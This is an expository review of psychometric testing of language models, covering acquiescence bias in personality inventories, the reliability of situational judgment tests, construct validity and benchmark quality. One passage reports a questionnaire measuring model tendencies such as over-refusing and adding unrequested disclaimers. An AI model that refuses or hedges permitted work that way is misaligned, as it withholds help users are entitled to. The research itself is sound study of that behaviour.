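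In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models the same 300-item inventory and counted each model as one test-taker. The inventory includes statements such as "I worry about things" and opposites such as "I keep my cool". An anxious person should agree with the first and disagree with the second. Someone who favors high ratings regardless of content will agree with both.

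The researchers averaged each test-taker's answers to the two kinds of statement separately. On neuroticism, the two averages correlated −.82 among 20,993 people, as expected if people respond to the content, but +.68 among the language models. In the researchers' statistical model, the share of stable variation that comes from this response bias is (1 + r)/2, where r is the correlation between the two averages. For neuroticism, the share is 9 percent for people and 84 percent for language models. Across all five traits, it ranged from 9 to 16 percent for people and from 81 to 90 percent for language models.

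Most of the 56 models were open, with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, and five of them answered every item with the same number. Excluding those five weakened the correlations but reversed none. The ten proprietary models showed less bias, but that is too few for a firm conclusion about the strongest models.

The bias can also make a test look reliable. Across 29 questionnaires and behavioral tasks, the models' answers were less internally consistent the more reversed items there were (r = −.95). Alphas ranged from .85 to .96 when nearly all the items were worded in the same direction, but there was almost no consistency when the two kinds were balanced. The Big Five inventory is close to balanced, so its 300 items were barely consistent across models, even though they were highly consistent across one model's characters. The two studies tested different models, but much of the contrast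 is probably because one compared characters and the other compared models.

A model's preference for high numbers has less effect on SJTs that ask for the best option, especially if researchers shuffle the options. But a general preference for friendly options could still raise its score if most of the credited answers were friendly. The GECo Management test limits this problem by crediting each conflict style equally often.

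### Consistent answers, unstable rankings

The chatbots mostly repeated their answers across the ten runs by Mittelstädt and colleagues, but a program that always picks the first option would do the same. A reliable test should also rank test-takers similarly when its items or wording change.

The published results allow a rough check with different items. This table splits the SJT-TW into its first six and last six situations, by their original numbers, and adds up how often each test-taker matched the key across the 12 picks in each half.

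| | Situations 1–6 | Situations 7–12 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.6 | 10.8 | 19.4 |
| Copilot | 10.6 | 6.9 | 17.5 |
| you.com | 9.2 | 8.0 | 17.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.5 | 8.5 | 15.0 |
| ChatGPT | 9.2 | 5.5 | 14.7 |
| Pilot applicants, mean | 7.8 | 7.1 | 14.8 |

Across the five chatbots, scores on the first six situations correlate −.40 with scores on the last six. Copilot ranks first on the first six and fourth on the last six, while Claude ranks fourth and then first. On situation 1, Claude missed both picks in all ten runs, and the you.com assistant got both right every time.

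Another split, between odd-numbered and even-numbered situations, gives a higher correlation of +.52, which mainly shows that five chatbots are too few to establish much. Cronbach's alpha, which doesn't depend on a particular split, is about .23, compared with .44 to .67 in people. These figures count only matches and ignore the points lost for choosing the opposite answer, but such choices were rare. Claude was very consistent from run to run (a kappa of .93), but its lead over the other chatbots depended heavily on which situations the test included.

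Scores also vary with wording. In *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025), people's scores on a Big Five questionnaire barely changed when researchers reworded the questions, with agreement between versions of .88 to .93, where 1 is perfect. Agreement was generally lower for the four models tested. An SJT could be less sensitive to wording because it offers concrete actions, but ten runs with one prompt can't test that.

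### Do people and models find the same items hard?

If people and models reach their answers in similar ways, they should struggle with the same items, and to some extent they do. The share of people who get an item right correlates .46 with the share of model answers that are correct, both on the SJT-TW and across 105 items from the five emotional intelligence tests.

Researchers have drawn different conclusions from this. Schlegel and colleagues call their correlation moderate to high and suggest that people and models may use the cues in the text similarly. Mittelstädt and colleagues suggest that competent social judgments may not require the mechanisms that people use.

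The SJT-TW correlation is also imprecise because it rests on only 24 picks, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about .07 to .73. Leaving out the best answer to situation 2, which the chatbots got right far more often than the applicants, raises the correlation to about .59. The interval for the 105 items is narrower, about .29 to .60. People's and models' average scores on the five tests correlate about .69, so part of the 105-item correlation may arise because some tests are easier than others for both.

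Even a precisely estimated correlation between item difficulty for people and for models wouldn't show that both choose answers by the same process. An SJT item can be easy for both because its wording is clear, because three of its four options are obviously bad, or because the credited option has a pleasant tone. An item can also be hard for both because its key is debatable, or because models have learned common human misconceptions from text.

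Chatbots' mistakes also don't settle whether the tests measure the same thing in models as in people. Mittelstädt and colleagues found that when chatbots missed the credited answer, they usually chose the option experts had ranked next best, as people did. But any test-taker with a rough sense of which options are good will tend to make the same kind of mistake.

Researchers could learn more by changing the items, for example by removing the stems for models, as Krumm and colleagues did for people. If models' accuracy then rose and fell on the same items as people's did, it would be harder to attribute the pattern to how easy the items are in general. This result would show that people and models depend on the same information, though not that they use the same process.

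### Is it teamwork or just a better model?

Researchers could also look for constructs in the pattern of scores across many tests. If models that do well on one teamwork test also do well on others, the tests may measure teamwork, or the scores may rise together because larger models tend to do better at almost everything. If scores on a teamwork SJT and a coding test each correlate .80 with model size and have nothing else in common, they will still correlate .80 × .80 = .64 with each other.

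To address this, Kearns (2025), in the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, proposes combining latent factor models with scaling laws. Psychologists often use latent factor models to infer a few underlying abilities from the correlations between many scores. Applied to language models, these tend to find one dominant factor that mostly reflects size. Computer scientists use scaling laws to predict performance from size, but their versions leave out measurement error. In the combined approach, size influences a language model's capabilities, which in turn influence its scores, with some error.

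On public leaderboard results, this combined model fit better than the ordinary factor model, after allowing for complexity, and removed the dominant size factor. It also predicted scores on benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models) left out of the analysis better than the scaling-law approach did. The method could help show whether SJTs measure anything beyond general capability. But the leaderboard included no SJTs, and predicting other benchmark scores doesn't show that a capability matters in use.

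Many benchmark studies offer less evidence than this. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters* (unrelated to the police-officer study with a similar title), had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. They found that:

- 78 percent of the articles defined what they wanted to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested.
- 53 percent presented some evidence of construct validity.
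- 32 percent compared models with people, and 31 percent compared the results with a more realistic setting.
- Only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The exact percentages depend on the reviewers' judgment. Agreement between two reviewers of the same article averaged .52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Still, errors of that size could hardly turn 16 percent into a majority.

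Some of the published evidence is also weak. Lv and colleagues say their emotional intelligence benchmark has high construct validity, partly because it separates types of model, such as those strong in reasoning about emotions and those strong in social sensitivity. But a test of vocabulary or response length might also separate models, so the separation shows only that the scores reflect some difference between them. Identifying that difference requires other evidence.

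Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, including defining the phenomenon precisely and measuring its parts separately. For an SJT, that would mean separate scores for knowing how to settle conflicts and knowing how to plan work, instead of one score for "social competence". They also recommend controlling for unrelated skills, choosing items that represent the whole range of tasks, and explaining the limitations of any reused dataset. The last two are a problem for anyone who reuses an SJT written for people. Its 12 situations may represent what team consultants find important in human teams, but an AI assistant may face different ones, such as two users giving it contradictory instructions.

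### Constructs of their own

Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests specific to AI. They compare using human tests to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of 0 wouldn't mean the robot is dead. They think researchers should first find out how models differ. Anxiety might be a meaningless trait for a model, while some other trait might make sense only for models.

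*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* shows that this isn't enough. Its questionnaire has 300 items about tendencies such as refusing too much or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. The answers of 25 models formed five factors with alphas of at least .93. But the questionnaire scores correlated only .09 on average with 151 people's ratings of samples of the models' ordinary replies. The correlation was −.14 for guardedness, the trait people rated most reliably.

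The questionnaire's short scenarios with four options and its direct statements also ranked the models in unrelated ways (an average correlation of −.07). So a test can be bad even when its construct was designed for models. The problem may lie in asking models to describe themselves. In that case, guardedness could still be a useful construct if researchers measured it from ordinary replies.

Models are easier to experiment on than people, which is a great advantage for this research. On one definition of validity that Sühr and colleagues discuss, a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. Psychologists can rarely check this by changing one attribute of a person and leaving the rest alone. With a model, researchers could train one copy to settle disagreements better in simulated teamwork, without showing it any SJT items,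 and train another copy on something unrelated. If only the first copy's SJT score rose, that would be good evidence that the test is sensitive to teamwork skill in that model. Researchers could also train a copy on SJT items and see whether its teamwork improved.

The main reply to the call for new constructs is that many useful claims don't need one. A heart rate monitor doesn't work on a robot arm, but a weighing scale does, even if its makers had only people in mind. Similarly, we can check whether a model usually picks the action that experienced consultants recommend by comparing its picks with theirs, without assuming that it has a human trait called teamwork.

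This reply is right about narrow claims, and Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks can be useful for ranking models. But they warn that a comparison between models and people on one task may not hold on another. The comparison can change even within one test. On the SJT-TW, Copilot clearly outscored the pilot applicants overall, but on the last six situations it matched the experts slightly less often than the applicants did.
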